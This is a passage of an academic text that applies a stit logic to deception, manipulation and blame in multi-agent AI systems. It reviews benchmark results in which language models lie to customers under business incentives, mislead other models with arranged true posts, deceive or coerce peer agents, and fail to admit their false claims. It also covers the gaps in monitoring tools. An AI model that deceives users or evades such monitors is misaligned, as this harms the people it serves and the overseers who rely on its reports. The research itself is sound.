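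Some logics avoid the problem by assuming that coalition members share what they know. In *Knowledge Sharing in Coalitions* (2015), two guessers can win a shell game together because sharing lets one of them tell apart two situations that it could not distinguish alone. But if the pharmacy's programs shared automatically, the adviser would know about the risk and the case could not arise. To judge a system whose agents failed to share, the modeller has to represent sharing as something they can do or omit.

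One way is to look at the moment before the advice:

◇[H cstit] X B_adviser ¬φ ∧ X GroupDeceives(H, j, φ)

The first half means that the group could have made the adviser believe, in time, that the claim was false. It uses belief rather than knowledge because an EVAL adviser can't come to know from a warning that the claim is false, since it already knows that the records agent could send the same warning about a safe drug.

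This clears the unreachable chemist and the two unconnected programs, but not a chemist who could have written to the pharmacy and had no reason to. Sharing may also be possible but forbidden, as *Permissible Knowledge Pooling* (2024) points out for sensitive information. For example, the records agent might have learned of the risk from another patient's confidential file. The condition should therefore cover only options the agents were permitted to take, and leave out people with no duty to speak. EVAL has no operators for duties or permissions, so these have to come from outside the logic.

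The repair also creates a loophole, because a company that keeps its programs apart to keep the adviser uninformed passes the test at the time of the advice. To catch such a company, the model must include it in the group and start earlier, when the company could still have connected the programs.

### Constructed case 2: a filter and a truthful adviser

John now wants a treatment plan for his back. Plan A would be good for him, plan B neutral and plan C bad. A filter removes plan A from the list because its provider pays the website no commission. The adviser then tells John that plan B is the best one available, which is true, and he takes it. He would have chosen plan A if it had been on the list.

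A definition based on false claims fails here because the adviser makes none. The candidate definition of group deception also fails, at least for the claim that plan B is the best available, because that claim is true.

John may also conclude that nobody has removed anything from the list. This belief is false, and the two agents have in effect told him a half-truth together. The group definition can cover this case if the adviser could have prevented the belief by mentioning the filter. But if John has no opinion about how the list was made, all his beliefs are true, and no definition that requires a false belief applies, although the system has steered him to a worse plan.

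EVAL does register influence by restriction here, but it would do so equally if the website had announced the removal. What is missing is a condition on concealed options. It requires the changes described earlier that let covert acts go unnoticed, and it has three parts (*removed* means that the system has taken plan A away):

1. DKpost_H [H dstit] X ¬can(A): the group knowingly takes plan A away from John.
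2. DKpost_H [H dstit] X ¬K_John removed: the group knowingly keeps him from knowing this.
3. ◇X(Rat_John ∧ choose(A) ∧ good_John): in some open history, a rational John chooses plan A and it is good for him.

The first two parts of the condition need separate operators. If they shared one, the combined result would be avoidable simply because the filter could have left plan A on the list, even if the system had no way to tell John anything. With separate operators, the second part requires an open history in which the filter removes the plan and John knows it. The condition also needs a group, because if the adviser could have mentioned the filter, the filter alone does not guarantee John's ignorance, and the adviser alone does not remove the plan.

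The third part exempts spam filters and shops that withdraw dangerous products. The condition still has a large gap, because it does not cover a website that moves plan A to the fortieth page instead of removing it. Covering this case would require a model of which options users notice.

It is debatable whether the filtered list is deception or manipulation. Many philosophers distinguish the two by whether someone intentionally causes a false belief, but Cohen rejects this criterion. A modeller who accepts it should call the filtered list covert manipulation and keep "deception" for the version in which John draws the false conclusion.

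### An experiment with true statements

Teams of language models can mislead in a similar way. In *Lying with Truths*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a team that tries to make other models believe a chosen story without showing them a false post. A Writer drafts a narrative from true social-media posts. An Editor splits it up and arranges the pieces to suggest a causal link that none of them states. A Director plays the part of the reader, rejects anything untrue and sends back whatever does not mislead enough. Several accounts that the team controls then publish the pieces.

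The material came from Twitter rumours about six news events, including the attack on Charlie Hebdo and the Germanwings crash. Posts labelled as true or as non-rumours were the evidence, and false or unverified rumours were the stories. The targets were 14 models acting as neutral analysts. On average, proprietary models adopted the story in 74.4% of cases and open-weight models in 70.6%. Individual models ranged from 42.4% (Claude 4.5 Haiku) to 91.5% (Claude 3 Haiku). Models that judged the analysts' reports accepted the story more than 60% of the time.

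The comparison between teams matters most here. Hu and colleagues ran it on the Charlie Hebdo material:

| Who prepares the posts | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full team | 77.0% |
| Team without the Editor | 69.7% |
| Team without the Director's debate | 63.5% |
| A single model | 26.8% |

A safety test of one model at a time would have missed most of this effect. The order of the posts, which gives the "montage" method its name, contributed only about seven points.

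Hu and colleagues also report that stronger reasoning makes models easier to mislead, though their results only partly support this. Open-weight models trained to reason were misled more often than ordinary models of the same size (79.2% against 67.1% at seven billion parameters), but among the GPT-4.1 models the largest was the hardest to mislead.

The results should also be read with caution because the experiment was a text-only simulation, without ranking algorithms or ordinary users who object. The news events date from 2014 and 2015, so the rumours may have been in the victim models' training data, and the models are well behind today's best. Some of the stories were merely unverified, so a success does not always mean that the victim believed something known to be false. Hu and colleagues discuss possible defences but do not test any. *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues,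 2026) describes a tool that checks whether a conclusion rests on claims that still stand. Such a tool would probably not help here, because the true posts still stand.

The team is less innocent than the pharmacy's programs, since the Director selects posts because they mislead. But it doesn't meet even the group definition of deception, because EVAL requires the group to know that the victim will believe the story, and a team that succeeds three times in four doesn't know that. The analysts who pass the story on are a clearer case of misleading without deceiving, because they believe what they report, although Hu and colleagues call them implicit colluders.

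### Responsibility for what another agent does

If no part of a system deceives, someone may still be responsible for the result. Leturc and Bonnet prove a principle that lawyers know as *qui facit per alium facit per se*, "he who acts through another does the act himself":

(D_i E_j φ ∨ D_i D_j φ) → E_i φ

If i deliberately gets j to bring about φ, whether or not j does so deliberately, then i brings about φ. The proof is short:

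1. Deliberate effects are real effects, so i's actions lead to j's bringing about φ.
2. Whatever j brings about is true.
3. So i's actions lead to φ.

Leturc and Bonnet conclude that a manipulator shares responsibility for illegal acts by the manipulated agent. In the filtered list example, a company that deliberately has its filter remove plan A has therefore removed plan A itself. The theorem is less useful for the pharmacy. If the company never meant the adviser to give anyone a false belief, the premise is false and the theorem doesn't apply. The theorem also shows only that i's actions lead to φ, which includes side effects, so blame requires further argument.

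In EVAL, the link is even weaker when the intermediary chooses freely, because influence guarantees the result only if the intermediary is rational. A company can therefore always reply that John might have refused.

Lorini and Sartor (2015), in *Influence and Responsibility*, start from the law on accomplices. They define an influence-based responsibility, which an agent bears for causing another agent to commit a violation. This definition takes norms into account, but it applies only when one has been violated. In the pharmacy, the adviser sincerely recommended a drug and John took it, and both may have done so without breaking any rule. If so, the company has no influence-based responsibility. If the adviser has a duty to consult the clinical files before recommending a drug, and the company gives it no access to them, then the company is responsible for causing the adviser's violation.

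In such cases it helps to distinguish causal from normative responsibility for the actions of others, as Sartor and Lorini (2021) do in *The ethics of controllability as influenceability*. The pharmacy's decision to keep its programs apart may have helped cause John's addiction even if no norm forbade it. Sartor and Lorini also examine when influence over an autonomous agent amounts to control over whether it promotes or harms certain values. A company that configures both programs has a good deal of such control, so the adviser's autonomy is a weak excuse for the company.

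Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2022), in *A Stit Logic of Responsibility*, separate acting from knowing, which is just how the pharmacy's programs divide the work. They define causal and informational responsibility, each in an active and a passive form. (A third kind concerns intentions, which neither program has here.) Let φ be "John will believe that the drug is safe, although it is not". At world a, the definitions give these results:

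| Kind of responsibility | Condition | Adviser | Records agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, active | The agent sees to it that φ | Yes | No |
| Causal, passive | φ is true, and the agent does not prevent it | Yes | Yes |
| Informational, active | The agent knows that it sees to it that φ | No | No |
| Informational, passive | φ is true, and the agent knows that it does not prevent it | No | Yes |

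The passive conditions do not require that the agent *could* have prevented φ, so the records agent meets them even though its only option is to do nothing. The distant chemist would also meet the causal condition. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen blame an agent only if it also has an obligation. In their logic, an agent ought to bring something about only if all of its best available actions guarantee it, so an agent that cannot prevent John's false belief has no obligation to prevent it.

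Blame therefore depends on how the deployer built the system. If the records agent has a working channel to the adviser and ought to use it, its failure to do so is a fault in that agent. If it has no such channel, neither agent is to blame, and one has to examine what the deployer could have done earlier.

Blomberg argues in *How to be morally responsible for another's free intentional action* that someone who intentionally creates the conditions for another person's free action, and thereby causes it, can be fully blameworthy for it, though not necessarily the only one to blame. On this view, John's making the final choice need not reduce the deployer's blame. This applies to the company that removes plan A so that John will take plan B, but to the pharmacy only if it kept its adviser ignorant in order to sell the drug. If the pharmacy separated the programs to protect patients' privacy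 and overlooked the consequence, the charge is negligence, which none of the formulas in this section expresses.

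## Checking the premises on a working AI system

A derivation shows that a verdict follows from its premises. Whether a real adviser, such as a pharmacy's chatbot, meets those premises is an empirical question, and each premise requires a different observation.

| Premise | Observation that would support it | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser knows the truth | It answers correctly when it has nothing to gain from a false answer | Whether it draws on the same information when it gives advice |
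| The user trusts the adviser | Users who read the claim accept it, and similar users who have not read it do not | Whether the adviser knows that this user will accept it |
| The user chooses rationally | The user's choices fit beliefs and preferences that the user reported beforehand | Whether the user is an optimist or a pessimist |
| The restriction takes effect | A test user tries to take the removed option and fails | Whether a real user would have chosen it |

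### Testing what the adviser knows

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) presents KnownLieBench, a benchmark that tests what a model knows before testing whether it lies. The model works in customer service for a fictional company, which may, for instance, prefer to give store credit when a customer is entitled to a credit card refund. The 112 cases cover eight areas, including airline refunds, health-insurance claims and debt collection. A law or a retailer's published policy settles each case. The customer is entitled to the remedy in 64 cases, and the company may refuse it in the other 48.

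Before each conversation, the model receives the policy, the customer's record and the customer's message, with a note that no customer is present and nothing is at stake. It must then state whether the customer is entitled to the remedy. A case counts towards the lying rate only if the customer is entitled to the remedy and the model answered this question correctly.

The conversation has three versions. In the honest control, the model is told to follow the policy. In the incentive version, a private note gives it a business objective without mentioning lies. In the refund cases, this note warns that cash refunds will count against the model's record and tells it to avoid one "by any means available to you in the conversation". In the instructed version, the model is ordered to deny the entitlement and give a false explanation. Each version runs with customers of low, medium and high trust,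 for a total of 1,008 rounds for each of the 18 models.

The table gives the share of scored conversations in which the model lied. The ranges cover the three levels of trust.

| Model | With the incentive only | With instructions to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0–2% | 0–2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | 36–38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–16% | 86–88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47–50% | 94–98% |
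| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52–54% | 86–87% |
| Average of all 18 models | 24–25% | about 69% |

In the honest control, no model with published results lied in more than 2.1% of conversations. This comparison is also evidence about intention, because a model that makes false claims only when the company gains from them is probably making them for that gain. However, the note's phrase "by any means available" comes close to permitting lies, so a milder note might produce fewer of them.

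Another language model, GPT-5.1, labelled the lies and had to quote the false claim for each one. In a validation sample of 60 conversations, human annotators rejected about 9% of its lie labels.

### What a correct answer shows about belief

In EVAL, an agent knows everything that follows from its information. The model has the policy and the record in both the test and the conversation, and together they rule out every world in which the customer has no claim. An EVAL agent would therefore know about the entitlement without any test. A real model may fail to draw that conclusion, so the test checks whether it does. The 16 models with published pass rates answered correctly in 89% to 100% of the cases where the customer had a claim, but versions of the small Llama 3.1 8B scored only 67% to 73% on new cases in a separate training experiment.

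Passing shows that the model can work out the right answer, but not that it does so while writing the false one. The researchers looked for signs of this in two models with a technique that translates internal activity into words the model might output. They measured how strongly this activity favoured "yes" over "no" in 16 simple questions about entitlement. In Qwen3.5-27B, the signal still separated valid from invalid claims at the end of the question, even when the model was told to deny them, and dropped when the model began its answer. Llama 3.1 8B showed only the drop. The researchers warn against treating the signal as a direct measure of belief.

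The test also covers only one fact, the entitlement, but the lying rate includes invented fees and deadlines. Among 15 models with stored conversations, the average lying rate under the incentive was 21.9%. It falls to 14.7% if we count only lies from conversations in which the model never mentioned the entitlement.

The larger gap is that KnownLieBench does not test whether the model knows the customer will believe its claim, which EVAL requires for deception. The results make it doubtful that the models knew this. Among the 11 models that lied most readily, customers with low trust caught 72% of the lies told under the incentive, and customers with high trust still caught 32%. If a model could not tell whether it would get caught, even its successful lies are not deception in EVAL. The benchmark therefore measures lying in roughly the sense used by van Ditmarsch and colleagues, which requires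 only that the speaker believe the statement is false. Researchers could narrow the gap by adding a second neutral question, in which they show the model the conversation so far and ask what this customer will believe if the model denies the refund.

### Testing the user's trust

The customer in these conversations is another language model, GPT-4o mini. A hidden trust score between 0 and 1 determines how readily it checks the policy. In most areas, a lie succeeds only if the customer does not detect it and the company keeps the money or withholds the service. For the same 11 models, the success rate of lies under the incentive rose from about 18% at low trust to 58% at high trust.

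Trust had almost no effect on how *often* models lied. They may have been unable to tell customers who were likely to accept what they heard from those who were likely to check it, or they may have recognized the difference and ignored it. If they could not tell them apart, the premise that the adviser *knows* the user trusts it is false, even in conversations where the user does trust it.

The researchers wrote the rules for the customer's trust, so the success rates do not measure how far people trust chatbots. To measure that, a company could show a claim to a random half of its users and then ask both halves what they believe about it. General satisfaction scores would not be enough, because in EVAL, trust concerns a particular speaker and claim.

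### Measuring influence between AI agents

Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, put one AI agent in the adviser's role and another in the user's. In three of their five scenarios, the agent in the user's role reviews something it ought to reject: a product feature that violates EU data-protection rules, code with a security flaw, or a research report that hides a departure from its registered plan. In the fourth, two assistants negotiate a meeting time. In the fifth, one AI researcher tries to draw another away from its line of research by posting on a shared forum.

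They define three kinds of influence by how each one works:

- **Persuasion** supplies information, arguments or framings that make the requested action the target's preferred one.
- **Deception** introduces false information into the target's reasoning.
- **Coercion** changes the target's incentives by threatening and imposing costs.

In EVAL, deception is a form of persuasion, while Smith and colleagues treat the two as separate. Persuasion in their sense can also change what the target wants, whereas the target's wants are fixed in EVAL. All three of their measures are closer to what EVAL calls influence, because they record what the target does, not what it believes. Their grader counts a statement as false only if the scenario's documents contradict it, so a misleading truth or an omission does not count as deception.

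The researchers told the influencer which method to use and compared the results with baseline runs in which it only presented the proposal. Six models acted as influencers and three as targets. In the three review scenarios, the targets approved about 8% of proposals at baseline. The table gives the increase in percentage points.

| Method | Runs with a valid attempt | All runs with the instruction | Estimated effect of an attempt |
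|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 35.5 | 31.2 | 41.7 |
| Persuasion | 17.7 | 18.9 | 20.4 |
| Coercion | 15.0 | 5.7 | 9.5 |

A valid attempt is a run in which the influencer tried the assigned method and broke none of the other rules. Including only valid attempts may distort the comparison, because those runs may differ from the rest in other ways. Including all runs avoids this, but the result then also reflects refusals. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, refused to coerce in 95% of its runs.

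The estimated effect of an attempt addresses both problems. It is roughly the effect of the instruction divided by the increase in attempts that the instruction causes. Across all deception runs, the instruction raised approval by 31.4 points and the share of runs with a false claim by 75.3 points, so the estimate is 31.4 / 0.753 ≈ 41.7 points.

This calculation assumes that the instruction affects approval only by leading to attempts, which is not quite true. Runs with an instruction to deceive but no countable false claim ended in approval 18 points more often than baseline runs. One likely reason is that these influencers could keep arguing after a rejection, while baseline runs stopped at the first decision. Correcting for this lowers the estimates to about 36 points for deception and 6 for coercion.

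The methods also overlapped. Although the instructions for persuasion forbade fabrication, 57% of those runs contained a false claim.

In the meeting scenario, deception raised the influencer's average score by 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, while persuasion had no clear effect. In the research scenario, where Smith and colleagues tested only persuasion, targets switched direction 21 percentage points more often.

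These figures support only one of the two conditions for "deliberately sees to it that". Targets rarely approved the proposals at baseline, so approval was not inevitable. But the influencer's choice must also guarantee the result, and it did not, because even deception runs with a false claim ended in approval only 43% of the time. To apply EVAL to such systems, a modeller would have to replace the guarantee with a probability, or restrict the verdict to situations in which the message almost always works.

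Smith and colleagues also asked each influencer afterwards whether it had stated anything it believed to be false. In 65% of the deception runs, the influencer made a false claim and admitted it. In another 12.5%, it made a false claim but didn't admit it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 admitted its false claims 18% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro always did. The lack of an admission is therefore poor evidence that an influencer was sincere, though an admission is some evidence that it lied.

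### Testing whether the target chooses rationally

Any choice can look rational if one infers the preferences from the choice. The meeting scenario avoids this by fixing the preferences beforehand. Each assistant's calendar has one preferred slot, some acceptable slots and some undesirable ones. The influencer scores 1 for its preferred slot, 0.5 for an acceptable one, and 0 for an undesirable slot or no meeting. One slot is acceptable to both sides, but each side's preferred slot is undesirable for the other.

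With three grades of outcome, EVAL's definitions of rationality apply directly. An optimist holds out for its preferred slot as long as it thinks the other side might plausibly give in. A pessimist takes the compromise, since holding out may leave it without a meeting. At baseline, 97% of negotiations ended on a slot acceptable to the influencer. When influencers were instructed to persuade, 35% of negotiations ended without a meeting, usually after the target had offered a compromise. This looks like optimism, but influencers were also instructed to hold their position, so they may simply have been following instructions.

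The targets are just as hard to classify. Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.4 mini accepted the influencer's preferred slot in 47% and 62% of persuasion runs, although it was bad for them. If we score targets the same way, an optimist would accept that slot only if it no longer found the compromise plausible. For a pessimist, giving in and holding out have equally bad worst outcomes, so either choice is rational. An experimenter could tell these explanations apart only by asking the target what it expects before it chooses.

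### Testing whether a restriction takes effect

The coercion in these experiments has harmful consequences but does not remove the target's options. Influencers can file a report about the target's performance, log its review as an obstacle to a release, or damage the record of a named person, but the target can still reject the proposal. In an earlier design, the influencer could revoke the target's access to tools or limit its use of them. The researchers replaced these powers after practitioners they consulted found them unrealistic, because organisations keep such permissions separate. The researchers' list of coercive techniques includes closing off the option to delay or revise a decision, but they did not score that technique. We can therefore learn little from the results about a restrictor like Ann.

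Yet this premise may be the easiest to check, because it concerns what the software allows rather than what anyone believes. A tester can order a product before the restriction, try again afterwards, and look for other routes, such as a second search page or a telephone line. The test has to examine what the system did. KnownLieBench does this by reading the outcome from the state of the simulated system, so a model that only tells a customer that the refund has gone through is not counted as having issued one.

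Influence by restriction also requires that a rational user could have chosen the removed option. Sales from when the product was still on the list would provide some evidence of this.

### Checking influence automatically

In model checking, a program tests whether a formula is true in a given model of the system, whereas a proof shows that the formula holds in every model where the premises are true. Model checking has been largely impractical for logics with "sees to it that" operators because their trees of histories are usually infinite.

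*A Computationally Grounded Logic of Seeing-to-it-that* (Herzig, Lorini and Perrotin, 2022) replaces the tree with a finite list of facts. Besides ordinary facts, such as "the heating is on", the list records which agents control each fact and which are trying to change it. A fact changes if an agent who controls it tries to change it, and otherwise stays as it is. Agents can also control whether another agent controls a fact or tries to change it, so one agent may be able to make another try to open a window. The list determines the whole future, and the program generates the alternatives by varying the attempts.

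To check whether an agent sees to it that φ, the program keeps that agent's current choices fixed, varies everything else the agents might attempt, and tests φ each time. Herzig and colleagues prove that this check is PSPACE-complete for formulas about ordinary facts, so checking large models may take a very long time.

They apply the logic to Lorini and Sartor's definition of social influence. Agent 1 controls the heating and is switching it on. Agent 2 controls the window, which is open, and wants it closed whenever the heating is on. The formula to check is

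[1 infl 2]X(window closed) = [1 cstit]X(Rat_2 → [2 dstit]X(window closed))

Here agent 2 is rational if, at the next step, the window is closed or the heating is off. The check runs as follows:

1. Keep agent 1's choice fixed. Agent 2 may be doing nothing, closing the window now, or preparing to close it at the next step. The heating comes on in all three cases.
2. If agent 2 does nothing, the window is going to stay open while the heating is on. Agent 2 is then not rational, so the conditional is true by default.
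3. If agent 2 closes the window now, it will stay closed unless agent 2 opens it again. By leaving it closed, agent 2 deliberately sees to the result.
4. If agent 2 has prepared to close the window, it will close because of agent 2's choice, and agent 2 could have left it open.
5. The conditional is true in every case, so agent 1 influences agent 2.

The logic can also represent the removal of an option as a loss of control. In Herzig and colleagues' Odyssey example, Ulysses gives up control over whether he goes to the sirens' island. The sirens can still make him try to swim there, but he fails. Ann's case has the same form if she controls whether John can take a pill and removes that ability. He may keep going to the closet, but he no longer gets any pills.

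Much of the information needed to build such a model is available for a software system. Permission settings show which program controls which data, and logs of tool calls show what each program tried to change. The preferences in the rationality formula have to come from elsewhere. The logic also has no operators for knowledge or belief, so a checker for it could detect influence and restriction but not persuasion or deception.

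### Monitoring conversations and belief updates

Some recently proposed tools monitor an AI system while it runs. He and colleagues describe one in which a language model sorts each utterance into one or more of eight operations, such as observing something, supporting a hypothesis or revising a claim. A second program, which does not use a language model, records what each claim depends on and whether the claim still stands. It checks a new statement by tracing these links back, and accepts the statement only if everything it depends on still stands. This check takes time proportional to the size of the record.

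Suppose the bot tells John that a drug is safe because of a clinical trial, and later concedes that the trial was flawed. If it still cites the trial when recommending the drug as safe, the tool can flag the recommendation. This would help a modeller establish what the bot has told John and which claims it has withdrawn. But the tool tracks only public commitments, so it would not flag a recommendation based on a trial that the bot invented and never retracted. The result also depends on whether the language model has interpreted the utterances correctly.

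*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes storing an agent's beliefs in an explicit record. An auditor could see what evidence supported each change to a belief, how reliable the source was, and whether the change should spread to other agents. A filter would limit or reject poorly supported changes that seem to exploit a weakness. It should also matter whether apparently independent sources really are independent, since a seller could use a group of agents to fake demand for a product.

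Such a record would come closer to what EVAL requires, because one could compare an agent's entries before and after a message. However, Li and colleagues use "belief" as an engineering term for stored commitments that guide action and do not claim that language models have human-like beliefs. An entry supports a premise about belief only if the agent acts on it, and one would need to test whether it does.

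Another approach is to learn the trust relations. Sulc and Naddour (2025), in *Modal Logic Neural Networks*, had six copies of a language model negotiate a budget, with one acting as a saboteur. Their program scored how far each statement supported or contradicted the claim that the budget was fair, and learned to distrust agents whose own positions were inconsistent. When the saboteur was subtle and an honest agent was loud, the program found the saboteur in 12 of 15 runs, while a language model that read the same transcripts found it in 3. The program tests for coherence rather than truth or sincerity, so a saboteur that consistently defended the same falsehood could escape detection.

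None of these three methods shows what the adviser privately believes when it gives advice, what it knows about how the user will react, or what a human user believes. They also record only what happened, while "sees to it that" depends on what would have happened otherwise. In a laboratory, researchers can restart a conversation just before the recommendation and have the adviser say something else. With real customers, a company could withhold the message from a random sample, which would show how the message affects customers on average but not what John would have believed without it.
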